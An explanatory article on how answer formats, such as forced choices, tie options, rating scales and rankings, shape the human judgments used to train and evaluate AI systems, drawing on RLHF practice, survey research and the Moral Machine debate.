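# How answer formats and output schemas limit the values an AI system can learn and express

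## How a judgment becomes a recorded answer

People who build AI systems collect many human judgments and test which judgments the finished systems express. In both cases, somebody decides beforehand what an answer may look like, such as a choice between two texts, a number from 1 to 7, a label from a list, or a field that a computer program can read. A response format is the set of answers that a person or model may give, together with its layout and order. When a judgment does not fit the format, the parts that do not fit never reach the data used to train or grade the system.

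One considered answer to the question of whether a nurse may lie to a frightened patient would be: "Usually wrong, acceptable if the truth would do immediate harm, and I would want to know what the patient asked for." This answer contains a verdict, an exception and a request for a missing fact. It is shown below in four common formats, the last of which uses JSON, a plain-text notation that programs use to exchange labelled fields.

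| Format | Record | What a later reader can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | No | The general verdict |
| Score from 1 (never acceptable) to 7 (always acceptable) | 2 | The verdict and a rough degree |
| Choice between two model replies: A urges honesty, B suggests a comforting lie | A | That A seemed better than B, for some reason |
| JSON field "lying_acceptable" with the permitted values "true" and "false" | false | The general verdict, in a form that software can act on |

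Even the verdict is less certain than it looks in the table. A respondent with the same considered view would answer "yes" if they took "may" to mean "is it ever permissible". The 2 could equally come from someone who thinks lying is almost never acceptable and would make no exception for harm. The choice of A depends on how the two replies are written. Someone who approves of the lie might still pick A if B is clumsy or long-winded.

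### What a format can drop

A response format records different judgments as the same answer. "No" could be the considered answer above, an absolute ban on lying, or the guess of someone who never thought about it, and a reader can't tell which from the word alone.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, apply this idea to choices between two replies. In their model, a person's underlying response is A, B or neither, where "neither" covers ties, refusals, abstentions and replies the person cannot compare. A forced choice, which requires exactly one of the listed options, turns every "neither" into an A or a B. If the recorded answers split evenly, each person may be wavering at random, half the people may firmly prefer A and the other half B, or everyone may think "neither" and toss a coin. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no number of anonymous forced choices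 is enough to distinguish these three populations, although a developer would want to treat them differently.

A format can drop five things, and the considered answer about the nurse contains most of them.

The most obvious loss occurs when a person's judgment matches none of the options. Tie votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models, give some idea of how common this could be. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of models, and 21.1% where the two models were closely matched. Without a tie option, the visitors who declared ties would have had to pick one reply or leave.

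A record that holds only the chosen side also loses the strength of the preference, so a firm choice and a near-guess get the same weight. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two replies to their own past queries, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called one reply "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small (75 repeated comparisons), but the direction agrees with an older and larger project. For its *Llama 2* models (2023), Meta trained a model to predict annotators' choices about safety. It predicted 94.3% of them correctly when annotators had marked one reply "significantly better", but only 55.3%, barely above chance, when they had marked "negligibly better / unsure".

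A third loss is the conditions attached to a judgment, such as the nurse's exception for immediate harm. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) gave several models scenarios with no emergency, with civil unrest and with a natural disaster, and the models' answers changed sharply with the emergency. A single score for "may a state limit this right?" would hide those differences.

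Criteria can also conflict, as honesty and comfort do in the nurse's case. A single label records the respondent's final judgment but not whether any consideration weighed against it. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had crowdworkers label helpfulness and safety separately, and compared the result with labelling by one overall preference. The workers agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness labels and 66.5% of safety labels, but on only 61.7% of overall labels. One plausible explanation is that an overall label makes each worker weigh helpfulness against safety privately, and they weigh them differently.

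Finally, a recorded choice does not show the annotator's reasons. Two annotators may both choose the honest reply, one because lying betrays trust and the other because the dishonest reply had a spelling mistake. Some projects do ask for reasons. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators justify each choice in one or two sentences, but they computed the overall preference for each pair by averaging only the numerical scores.

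### From recorded choices to a trained model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five AI companies have published about their training, describes such models in their first stage as next-word predictors. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Asked about the nurse, a model might give a probability of 50% to opening with "No", 20% to "Yes" and 30% to "It", as in "It depends" (these figures are invented). If only yes and no are permitted, the software either discards the "It" answers afterwards or blocks that token in advance. Either way, the remaining probabilities rescale to about 71% "No" and 29% "Yes", which makes the model look more decided than it was.

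Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, changes those probabilities. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers begin with a model that can already follow instructions. Annotators, who may be people or models standing in for them, read a prompt and two or more replies and record which they prefer. The developers use these records to train a second model, the reward model, to give any reply a single score. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one reply over another depends on the difference between their scores. Finally, the first model writes many new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the tokens in high-scoring replies more likely.

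The format limits what annotators can record on screen, and the reward model then narrows that record further, to a single score for each reply. Annotators never read most of the replies it scores. If they kept preferring honest replies about patients, the trained model may well favour honesty even in an emergency where they would have made an exception. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons directly, but it depends on the same kind of record.

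### Formats in common use

Published projects draw on a fairly small stock of formats.

- Scores for a single reply. Lambert gives a 1–5 scale as the simple case. The project behind *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, used 1–7. Language models that act as judges get similar scales: the prompts in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) ask for a number from 0 to 10, or for one of five grades from "Very Bad" to "Very Good".
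- Yes/no marks. The thumbs up and thumbs down under a chatbot's reply are the familiar case. OpenAI's annotators also marked whether a reply gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment.
- Best of several. Labelers for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) picked the best of four texts.
- Rankings. The InstructGPT annotators put between four and nine replies in order, and could rank replies as equal.
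- Comparisons with a tie. Chatbot Arena has a tie button, and a five-point scale runs from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".
- Comparisons without a tie. A preference scale with an even number of points has no middle. Lambert describes an eight-point version from Anthropic's early work. *Llama 2* had annotators choose a side and then one of four degrees, and Wang and colleagues offered three degrees on each side plus "Neither response is valid".

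Training often uses something different from what the annotator entered. Anthropic's interface recorded the strength of each preference, but Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight. Wang and colleagues removed every sample that even one annotator had marked "neither". For the rest, they kept the three scores that agreed best, discarded the sample if those scores still lay more than two points apart, and rounded the average to a whole number. Some pairs come out at zero, and the dataset lists them as "A = B", although no annotator could have entered a zero. Under these rules, a zero can arise only when the three annotators split two to one over which reply was slightly better, so "A = B" marks a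 mild disagreement. The reward model does not train on those pairs.

There are decent reasons to keep formats narrow. An earlier version of the 2019 project collected ratings from 1 to 10, which can give more information per label, but its researchers found it hard to gauge how well the labelers were doing. Lambert adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, and labelers only need to do the former when they compare answers.

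It is hard to say whether the leading companies still use these formats. Chalkidis found that companies mostly disclose how annotators compare replies but say little about who the annotators are or how they were trained, and that recent documents include less about how companies collect human feedback than earlier ones did.

### Tests of a model's values

Lambert points out that "value" has two meanings in this field: a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning, and a moral principle in discussions of alignment. To evaluate a model's values in the moral sense, researchers repeatedly ask the finished model moral, political or cultural questions and treat the pattern in its answers as its position.

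The answer format also affects how outputs are recorded. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) used comparisons from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whose life to sacrifice in an unavoidable accident. The model has to name the person to sacrifice, and an output counts only if it matches one of the two identifiers offered. A reply that nobody should make such a choice would not be counted. Open questions only partly avoid this problem, because someone still has to sort the answers. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used the category "Refused" for both explicit refusals and any output that matched none of the other categories.

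Changing the answer format can reverse a model's answer. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gave three OpenAI models the proposition that one business model is better than another, 20 times in each of three formats. GPT-4o mini almost always answered "No" when the options were yes and no, but leaned towards "Yes" on a five-point scale and on a probability scale from 0 to 100. Answers from o4-mini changed comparatively little between formats. The test covered only one proposition and a few models that are no longer current, so it shows that a reversal can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

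Researchers also disagree about the direction in which forced choices shift models' answers. *GYROval* (2026) reviews three differing findings. In one study, models' survey answers became closer to random once researchers corrected for the order and labelling of the options. In another, models' cultural leanings grew stronger when researchers removed the closed options. A third study found reasonable consistency between multiple-choice and open answers.

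### Hidden values and answers without a value

GPT-4o mini may have answered "No" because the two-option format concealed a moderate leaning towards "Yes", or because it had no stable leaning and its answer depended on the format. The three sets of answers are not enough to tell which.

Human data has the same ambiguity, and the two possibilities need separate evidence. A format can hide an existing value. The considered answer about the nurse existed before anyone offered a yes/no box, and a better form could have recorded more of it. A format can also produce an answer where no settled value exists. Survey researchers call an answer a non-attitude when the respondent has no opinion but gives one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

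Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found cases of the second kind in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues classify the Kanye case differently, as a preference the annotator constructed on the spot, because the reply can seem balanced or evasive and the score depends on which comes to mind.

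They examined 44 such repeats and judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. Those shares don't show how common either is, because the 44 were chosen for being inconsistent, and the sorting relies on a judgment about whether the content gave anyone a basis for a preference. The cases show that the two problems need different remedies. More options, or a box for reasons, could recover the nurse's exception but would do little for the greeting, whose annotator already had a scale running up to 100 and used nearly all of it. Asking the same person the same question again exposed the problem there.

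## When the list of options leaves out an answer

Decades before anyone trained a chatbot, survey researchers found that a question's format can hide opinions people hold and record opinions they don't have. They usually study these problems with split-ballot experiments, in which interviewers put two versions of a question to comparable groups. If the groups answer very differently, the wording or format is the likely cause. *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (Schuman and Presser, 2006) archives the data from more than 200 experiments in 34 surveys.

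*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews many of the results and points out that when two versions of an opinion question get different answers, the experiment shows that the format matters but usually can't show which version came closer to what people think. A researcher can in principle check a reported wage against a payslip, but has nothing comparable for checking an opinion.

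### Open and closed questions

An open question lets people answer in their own words, while a closed question gives them a list of answers. In one of the archived experiments, researchers used both formats to ask people what they would most prefer in a job. The closed version offered high income, no danger of being fired, short working hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Only 1% of answers to the closed version fell outside this list, compared with nearly 60% of answers to the open version, where people named things like pleasant work, good conditions or liking the job.

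The list also changed how often people chose the answers on it. The table below adds two other comparisons to the job question. An introductory psychology text, *other problems with polls*, cites another Schuman and Presser result, on what children most need to prepare them for life. Pew Research Center's *Pew Question And Survey Design Article 1* (2025) reports the other comparison, on the issue that mattered most to voters in the 2008 US presidential election.

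| Question | Answer | Chose it from a list | Gave it in their own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most preferred in a job | Accomplishment (the nearest open category was "stimulating work") | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Most preferred in a job | Advancement or promotion | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Most important for children | To think for themselves | 61.5% | 4.6% |
| Deciding issue in 2008 | The economy | 58% | 35% |

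The gap between the columns has more than one explanation, so it doesn't show that the right-hand column is the truth and the left an artefact. A list can keep people from giving answers they would have preferred. It can also remind them of something they care about but would not have thought to mention. A parent may find it so obvious that children should think for themselves that the answer never comes to mind. Part of the difference may also come from how the open answers were sorted into categories.

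The experimenters suspected that their first list of job values was bad, so they built a new one from people's open answers and ran the comparison twice more. The new list still covered only 58% of the open answers, and the five categories common to both versions of the question still received different shares of the responses. Basing the options on what people say unprompted is sensible, but here it did not eliminate the difference between the versions.

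The format can also change conclusions about how groups differ in their values. In the first experiment, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from the list, but the open answers showed no such difference. The format therefore affected men and women differently, whereas analysts often assume that it shifts everyone's answers about equally and so leaves comparisons between groups safe. In favour of lists, however, Kalton and Schuman cite indirect evidence suggesting that well-built closed questions sometimes classify people more accurately than open ones.

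In the 2008 poll, people who saw the five listed issues could name another, but the share who chose the economy was still 23 points higher than in the open version. Letting people give an unlisted answer seems to be a weak substitute for listing it, and experiments with "don't know" show this much more clearly.

### "Don't know" and non-attitudes

Survey interviewers traditionally did not offer "don't know" as an answer, but accepted it if a respondent volunteered it. Kalton and Schuman describe two experiments that tested this practice by asking about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of. About 30% of people expressed an opinion anyway. When the question included a "no opinion" option, the share fell to 10% or less. Other researchers got similar results with an issue they had made up.

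A stronger version, called a full filter, first asks "Do you have an opinion on this?" and puts the main question only to those who say yes. It typically raised the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points over the traditional form. The rise was much smaller on one very familiar topic and much larger on an unfamiliar one.

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic account of such answers in 1964, using interviews that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin tosses. Converse proposed that some people have a fixed opinion and the rest have none and answer at random. If a share *s* of people hold fixed opinions and everyone else tosses a fair coin, the share who take the same side twice is *s* + (1 −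 *s*)/2. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives *s* = 0.3, so about 70% of the answers would be non-attitudes.

That figure assumes that people don't change their minds, though in reality some do. Converse's model fitted almost perfectly for a question about government and private business in housing and electricity, but less well for others. People who had shown a particular interest in a topic, in their own words elsewhere in the interview, gave much steadier answers than others did to the same questions, which is evidence against blaming the instability on badly written questions.

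The psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues made a respectable case for leaving "don't know" out of surveys. They argued that offering it encourages satisficing, which means settling for an easy answer instead of working out a better one. On this view, many people who choose "don't know" do have an opinion, and the survey fails to record it. Many survey organisations follow this advice.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the advice online by asking 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies. A random half also saw a "don't know" option. The researchers told everyone that they could skip questions. People who didn't see the option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions (0.05%), while those who saw it declined to take a side 15% of the time, and 38.5% of them answered "don't know" about the estate tax. One participant, who was asked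 the tax question again without the option, wrote to the researchers that the second answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

The skipping figure is probably the most useful one for a company that collects comparisons of chatbot replies. The company can't assume that annotators with no view will use a skip button, or leave hard cases blank when the instructions allow it. Annotators paid per item have even less reason to skip.

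The evidence suggests that leaving out the option does little to distort the overall result. Among people who took a side, the balance between support and opposition moved by about one percentage point on average, which could easily be chance. The largest shift was three points, on COVID vaccine mandates. The older experiments mostly found that, with the "don't knows" removed, the split between the remaining answers was almost the same whether or not the option was offered.

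The effects were larger than average among people who knew little about politics. Without a "don't know" option, those who answered at most one of five factual questions correctly split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax. With the option, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep it. On an infrastructure bill and on abortion, including the option reversed whether the least or the best informed appeared more supportive. These results are consistent with some uninformed people guessing when they have to answer, which pulls their group towards 50–50. But the predicted pattern did not appear on three of the eight policies. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that some people without a settled view rely on whatever consideration comes to mind, which can push a result in either direction.

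### What the middle of a scale means

People who favour neither side of a question seem likely to choose a middle option if one is offered. In the experiments that Kalton and Schuman review, explicitly offering one raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 20 percentage points in one series and by 15 to 49 in another. In one of these series, the extra neutral answers came proportionately from both sides, so the balance between the sides stayed the same, but in the other the balance changed in two of three experiments with three-point scales.

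*Middle alternatives revisited* examined why people choose the middle of a scale. In 2008, interviewers in Britain asked about 3,100 people one of three questions, on the European Commission's performance, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Each question had a five-point scale with "neither/nor" in the middle. The interviewers then asked anyone who chose the middle whether they had an opinion "right in the middle", had no opinion, or meant something else.

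Only 16%, 13% and 25% of the middle answers to the three questions were neutral opinions, and most of the others came from people with no opinion. On the European Commission, 30.3% of respondents chose "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied", so only about 5% of the sample were neutral in the sense an analyst would normally assume. Men and people interested in politics also appeared significantly more positive about the Commission until the hidden "don't knows" were recoded.

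A follow-up experiment found that adding a "don't know" option beside the scale had no effect on the number of middle answers. The likely reason is embarrassment. Among people who had no opinion, those who said they were interested in politics or science were more likely to choose the middle answer than those who said they had little interest. The researchers deliberately chose obscure topics, so this would be less common with familiar ones. Even so, it seems unsafe to assume that an annotator who picks "about the same" on a comparison screen has judged the two options equal, particularly when the annotator is supposed to be an expert.

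### The Moral Machine dispute

The best-known argument about a missing option in machine ethics concerns the Moral Machine, a website of crash dilemmas that researchers now also put to language models. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries and territories. Each scenario showed a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one, the brakes have failed, and the car can either stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it.

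The scenarios varied nine factors: humans or pets, staying on course or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, women or men, young or old, people crossing legally or illegally, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. Each session contained 13 scenarios. Since several factors usually differed at once, the researchers couldn't tell from a single click which ones mattered to the visitor. They therefore used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates each factor's influence from many choices between options that combine the factors in different ways.

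For each factor, the method gives a difference between two probabilities. For age, it is the probability that visitors spared young characters minus the probability that they spared old ones, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. The difference was 0.49, about what would result if visitors spared the young three times in four and the old one time in four. Visitors also strongly preferred sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Their preferences for sparing women, fit people and high-status people were weaker but clear.

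The 2018 study noted that a German ethics commission had ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age. It warned policymakers to expect a backlash if a car sacrificed children, but it did not tell them to overrule the commission.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that a visitor who wanted the car to ignore age or gender had no way to say so. In their first study, they randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two answer formats and asked separately about each of the nine factors except pets. One group had to choose, for instance, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other group could also answer that cars should treat the lives of men and women equally.

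In the forced-choice group, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of the group that could choose equal treatment chose it. Equal treatment was that group's most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

The original team, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, responded in the same journal with *Reply to*. They accepted that how preferences are measured can affect the result and that their visitors could not state a preference for equality, but argued that visitors could still act on one. The options in every scenario differed in at least two respects, so a person who thought gender irrelevant could decide on other grounds. If millions had done so, the estimated effect of gender would have been close to zero.

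Even so, a value near zero would have been hard to interpret, because it could just as well have come from a public split evenly between saving women and saving men. The estimate can show that a factor had little influence on average, but not that people thought it should have none.

Their more damaging criticism was about the wording. In the age question, two of the options were for the car to "kill" one group to save the other, while the third was for it to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally", with no mention of killing. The third option could just as accurately have been worded as indiscriminately killing children and elderly people, which sounds much worse.

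Bigman and Gray had anticipated this. Their second study, with 843 Americans, replaced the third option with one under which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but for lawfulness 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. The original team calculated that the equality answer had fallen by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

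Some of that fall may not be due to the wording, because the two studies recruited from different online panels and only the first included Britain. The drop was very uneven. For gender, the equality answer lost about five points and remained nearly unanimous, so a softer phrase can't explain most of that result, though it may explain a fair part of some other results.

In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions would depend only on features of the situation, such as how many people are at risk, while the other's would also depend on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the choices. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents had to accept or reject all the personal features together. Someone who wanted the car to spare children but ignore gender and social status had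 no option that matched their view.

The original team also had unpublished data from 585,531 people. After their 13 decisions, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, so a visitor could set it in the middle to treat the two alike.

| Factors | Estimate from the crash scenarios | Commonest slider setting |
|---|---|---|
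| Humans over pets, more lives, the young, people crossing legally | Strong preference | A clear preference for the same side |
| Staying on course, pedestrians, the fit, women | Weak preference | Equal treatment |
| Higher social status | Clear preference | Equal treatment |

Each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices they had just made, rather than in the middle. People often adjust too little from a starting point, so this may have helped confirm the strong preferences. The starting points also make the result for social status more convincing, since visitors had to drag that slider away from what their choices implied. Awad and colleagues took the status result as a possible sign of an implicit bias that people would be unhappy to see a car act on.

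An unlabelled midpoint doesn't separate people who hold an opinion from people who have none, a weakness that *Middle alternatives revisited* found in "neither/nor". A visitor who set the gender slider to the centre may have believed that gender must not count, or may just have had no view.

Each side has findings that the other's evidence doesn't overturn. Bigman and Gray showed that adding one option can change the majority answer to an otherwise identical question, and that forced choices are poor evidence that people want cars to discriminate by gender or status. They point out that making people choose between black and white victims might reveal a racial bias, but wouldn't show that the public wants racist cars. The original team showed that the size of the majority favoring equality can depend on how the option is phrased, and that the preferences for saving more lives and for sparing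 the young do not disappear when people can express equality.

The studies still disagree about age. About 80% of the participants in the first 2020 study wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider users mostly favoured the young. The formats may explain part of this. Someone who would give children slightly more weight could say so on a slider, but with only three options would have had to choose between equal treatment and a blanket rule to kill the elderly. The slider users had also volunteered for the website and had just spent 13 rounds weighing lives against each other. Awad and colleagues also suggest that people may have no single stable preference about age, and that each method may draw out a different part of their views.

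The dispute also shows why the percentage in a forced choice is a poor measure of how strong a preference is. In the crash scenarios, the preference for women was among the weak ones, yet 87.7% chose women when gender was the only difference. These results are compatible, because a slight preference can produce a large majority if nearly everyone shares it and the question gives them nothing else to go on.

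### Four judgments behind a forced choice

People can have at least four different reasons for not wanting to pick A or B. The table applies each reason to the case of the frightened patient, where one reply urges honesty and the other suggests a comforting lie.

| Judgment | What the person might say | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | "They're equally good." | Accept either reply |
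| Incomparability | "One is more honest and the other is kinder, and I can't rank them overall." | Keep both, or let the patient's situation decide |
| Lack of opinion | "I don't know enough about nursing to say." | Supply the facts, or ask someone who knows |
| Refusal on principle | "Nobody should choose for the patient. Ask what they want to know." | Look for a different reply |

A forced choice records all four as votes for honesty or for the lie. Saravanan and colleagues proved that more anonymous votes of the same kind would not reveal the original four. Asking the same person again would not reliably distinguish indifference from lack of opinion either, since both can produce random answers.

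People who reject the options on principle can distort forced-choice results more than people who guess at random, because their answers can look like a firm preference. The first 2020 study randomly assigned people to a format, so the two groups should have held much the same views about gender. If 87.7% of such people would save women when forced to choose, and 97.9% would choose equal treatment when it is offered, then at least 85.6% would do both (87.7 + 97.9 − 100), give or take sampling error. These people lean towards saving women but think the car should not act on that preference, and a forced choice records only the preference.

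A single "tie" or "neither" button would keep these people out of the A and B columns, but it would put all four judgments in the same new column. A short follow-up question about the reason, like the one in the British survey, seems better, though it would take more of the annotator's time.

### Why "neither is better" need not mean "equal"

Indifference and incomparability are the hardest pair to tell apart, since in both cases the person thinks neither option is better. Joseph Raz, Ruth Chang and other philosophers of value have developed the small-improvement argument, which distinguishes the two by slightly improving one of the options.

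A careful judge may think that neither the honest reply (A) nor the comforting one (B) is better than the other. If fixing one clumsy phrase in A produces A+, the judge will agree that A+ is slightly better than A. If A and B were exactly equal in value, A+ would also have to be better than B. But the judge may still think that neither A+ nor B is better, because the clearer phrase doesn't settle the conflict between honesty and kindness. In that case, A and B were not equal in value to begin with.

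So A is neither better nor worse than B, nor equal to it. Raz calls such options incommensurable, and treats it as the mark of this condition that a small improvement to one option does not make it better than the other. Chang thinks that they can still be compared, because there is a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equal". Two options are "on a par" when they are similar in overall value but differ so much in kind that a small improvement to one does not settle which is better.

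The main objection is that the judge's hesitation does not show that neither reply is better. Perhaps B is slightly better than both A and A+, and the judge can't see it. John Broome defends a related view, on which "better than" is vague, like "bald", and the two replies are a borderline case. It would then be indeterminate, rather than false, that A is better than B.

Chang answers the point about ignorance with cases where the judge seems to know everything relevant, such as which of two drinks tastes better to them. Someone who has just sipped a coffee and a tea can know how each tastes and still not rank them, and making the tea very slightly more fragrant need not change that. This reply is fairly persuasive for tastes but less so for a nurse's dilemma, where the judge may be missing facts about the patient or an argument that would settle the matter. It also does not answer the point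 about vagueness.

The argument suggests a practical check for annotators who report a tie between replies A and B. A researcher could improve A slightly, confirm that the annotator prefers the improved version to the original, and then ask them to compare it with B. An indifferent annotator should now choose the improved reply, while one who found the two incomparable may still decline to choose. The check would be noisy, because people overlook small differences, and it could not separate incomparability from ignorance or vagueness. It could still catch a mistake in the data without resolving the philosophical dispute, because on any of these accounts, an annotator who still declines to choose did not mean that the replies were equal. Recording their answer as "A = B" would imply that they prefer the improved A to B, which they declined to say.

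## Rating scales and rankings

A rating scale avoids some of these problems because a person can give two replies the same score instead of having to choose between them. But a score only has meaning in relation to the rest of its scale. The scale's designer chooses how many points it has, which points have verbal labels, and what numbers appear beside them, and each of these choices can change the answers.

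### How a scale affects the score

In July 1988, interviewers asked 1,032 West German adults to rate how successful they had been in life on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". About half saw the scale numbered from 0 to 10, and the others saw −5 to +5. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports that 34% of the first group chose the midpoint or lower, compared with 13% of the second. After the researchers recoded both scales to run from 0 to 10, the first group averaged 6.4 and the second 7.3.

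The researchers think that people use the numbers to work out what the labels mean. "Not at all successful" suggests an absence of success beside a 0 but failure beside a −5, and few people think they have failed at life. People might also be embarrassed to give themselves a negative number, so a follow-up experiment had 22 students interpret someone else's answer. Some read that a man had rated his satisfaction with his health at −4 on a scale from −5 to +5, and guessed that he had seen a doctor 2.2 times in the past month. Others read that he had chosen 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is the equivalent point, and guessed 1.0 times.

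Negative numbers on a rating scale don't always push answers upwards, so researchers can't correct for them in the same way every time. Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025), in *Between two minds*, expected an upward push but found the opposite when they analysed a 2015 survey of 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain. The survey asked about the effects of climate change, with answers from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". On the effect on people in the world, 82% of those who saw a scale of −5 to +5 chose a point below the middle, compared with 71% of those who saw 0 to 10. They suggest that negative numbers encouraged harsher judgments on a subject people already felt bad about. This explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and the differences in average scores were fairly small, but converting scores from one scale to the other by adding five seems unsafe.

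People also have trouble finding the middle of a scale when only its ends have labels. *On a scale from 1 to 10, how much do the numbers...* reports a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which people in France, Germany and Britain placed themselves between the extreme left and the extreme right. Some used a scale from 0 to 6 and others a scale from 1 to 7. In France and Germany the most common answer was 3 on both scales, although 3 is the middle of the first and left of the middle on the second. People probably look for the middle by halving the top number, which gives the correct answer of 3 on the first scale but 3.5 on the second, where the middle is 4. All three countries therefore looked more left-wing on the scale from 1 to 7, though people's ideology was related to their other opinions in much the same way on both scales. Developers often use a scale from 1 to 10 when a language model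 grades replies, and on that scale a 5 looks like the middle but is slightly below it.

Schwarz and colleagues cite the usual recommendation that rating scales have seven points, give or take two. Scales of about that length were the most reliable, and people were best able to tell their points apart. Schwarz and colleagues also cite a 1990 study in which scales with a verbal label on every point were more reliable than scales with labels only at the ends. However, the research firm MeasuringU describes older studies that found no such gain.

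Anyone who averages scores also assumes that the steps between points are equal. Suppose two annotators use a five-point scale and give reply A a 4 and a 4, and reply B a 2 and a 5. A averages 4 and B averages 3.5. But the annotators may reserve 5 for exceptional replies, so the step from 4 to 5 may be three times as large as the others. Recoding 5 as 7 would reflect this and keep all the scores in the same order, but B would then average 4.5 and beat A. No one can tell from the four scores alone which coding is right.

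Some statistical models estimate the size of the steps instead of assuming it. One is the graded response model, which Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, use to score personality tests. It assumes that a respondent has an underlying position η on each statement, and that a boundary κₖ lies just below each answer k. The chance of answering k or higher is

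P(answer ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(η − κₖ)),

which is one half when the respondent's position is exactly on the boundary. The model estimates the boundaries from many answers, and they don't have to be evenly spaced.

### Rating and ranking values

Ratings are particularly weak at measuring values, because most people think honesty, kindness and freedom are all very important. The psychologist Milton Rokeach argued that values by nature involve hard choices between attractive things, so a measure of values should force people to choose. His Value Survey asks people to rank two lists of 18 values each.

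The 1980 General Social Survey, a survey of American adults, compared the two formats. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities a child might have, including honesty, good manners, obedience and curiosity. A random third rated the importance of each quality on a five-point scale. The others did a shortened ranking. They picked the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of all.

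*The Measurement of Values for Children*, a technical report on the experiment, compares the answers of 973 parents. In both the ratings and the rankings, the top value was honesty and the bottom one was acting as a boy or girl should. The two average orderings had a correlation of 0.966, where 1 would be a perfect match. *The measurement of values in surveys*, Alwin and Krosnick's journal article on the same experiment, also reports that the two formats produced similar orderings for the group as a whole.

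The ratings and rankings showed different relationships between the values. Among parents who gave ratings, those who valued self-direction (good judgment, responsibility, curiosity) also tended to value conformity (obedience, manners, neatness), with a correlation of 0.68. This suggests that some parents want more of everything. In the rankings, self-direction and conformity were opposite ends of a single dimension, which suggests that parents choose between them.

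Rankings produce some of this opposition by arithmetic. Each person's ranks add up to the same total, so moving one value up moves another down. If *k* values vary equally in rank, the average correlation between two of them must be −1/(*k* − 1), which is about −0.08 for 13 values but −1 for two. Values that fall into two broad groups behave much like two values, because ranking one group higher pushes the other lower. A ranking could therefore show self-direction and conformity as opposites even if the parents who cared most about one also cared more than average about the other.

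Ratings have the opposite problem, because they let people give many qualities the same score. In the same survey, *Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) found that almost 10% of people gave all 13 qualities the same score, and another 10.9% gave the same score to all but one or two. People with less education made fewer distinctions, which is consistent with some respondents saving themselves effort. Krosnick and Alwin then used a statistical model that separates a general tendency to give high scores from the values themselves. In this model, the correlation between self-direction and conformity was −0.12 for the whole sample, and reached −0.47 as they removed people who made few distinctions.

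This result supports the case for rankings, but the test is partly circular. Removing people who called everything important also removes anyone who sincerely thinks so, and those who remain will look more like they are making trade-offs.

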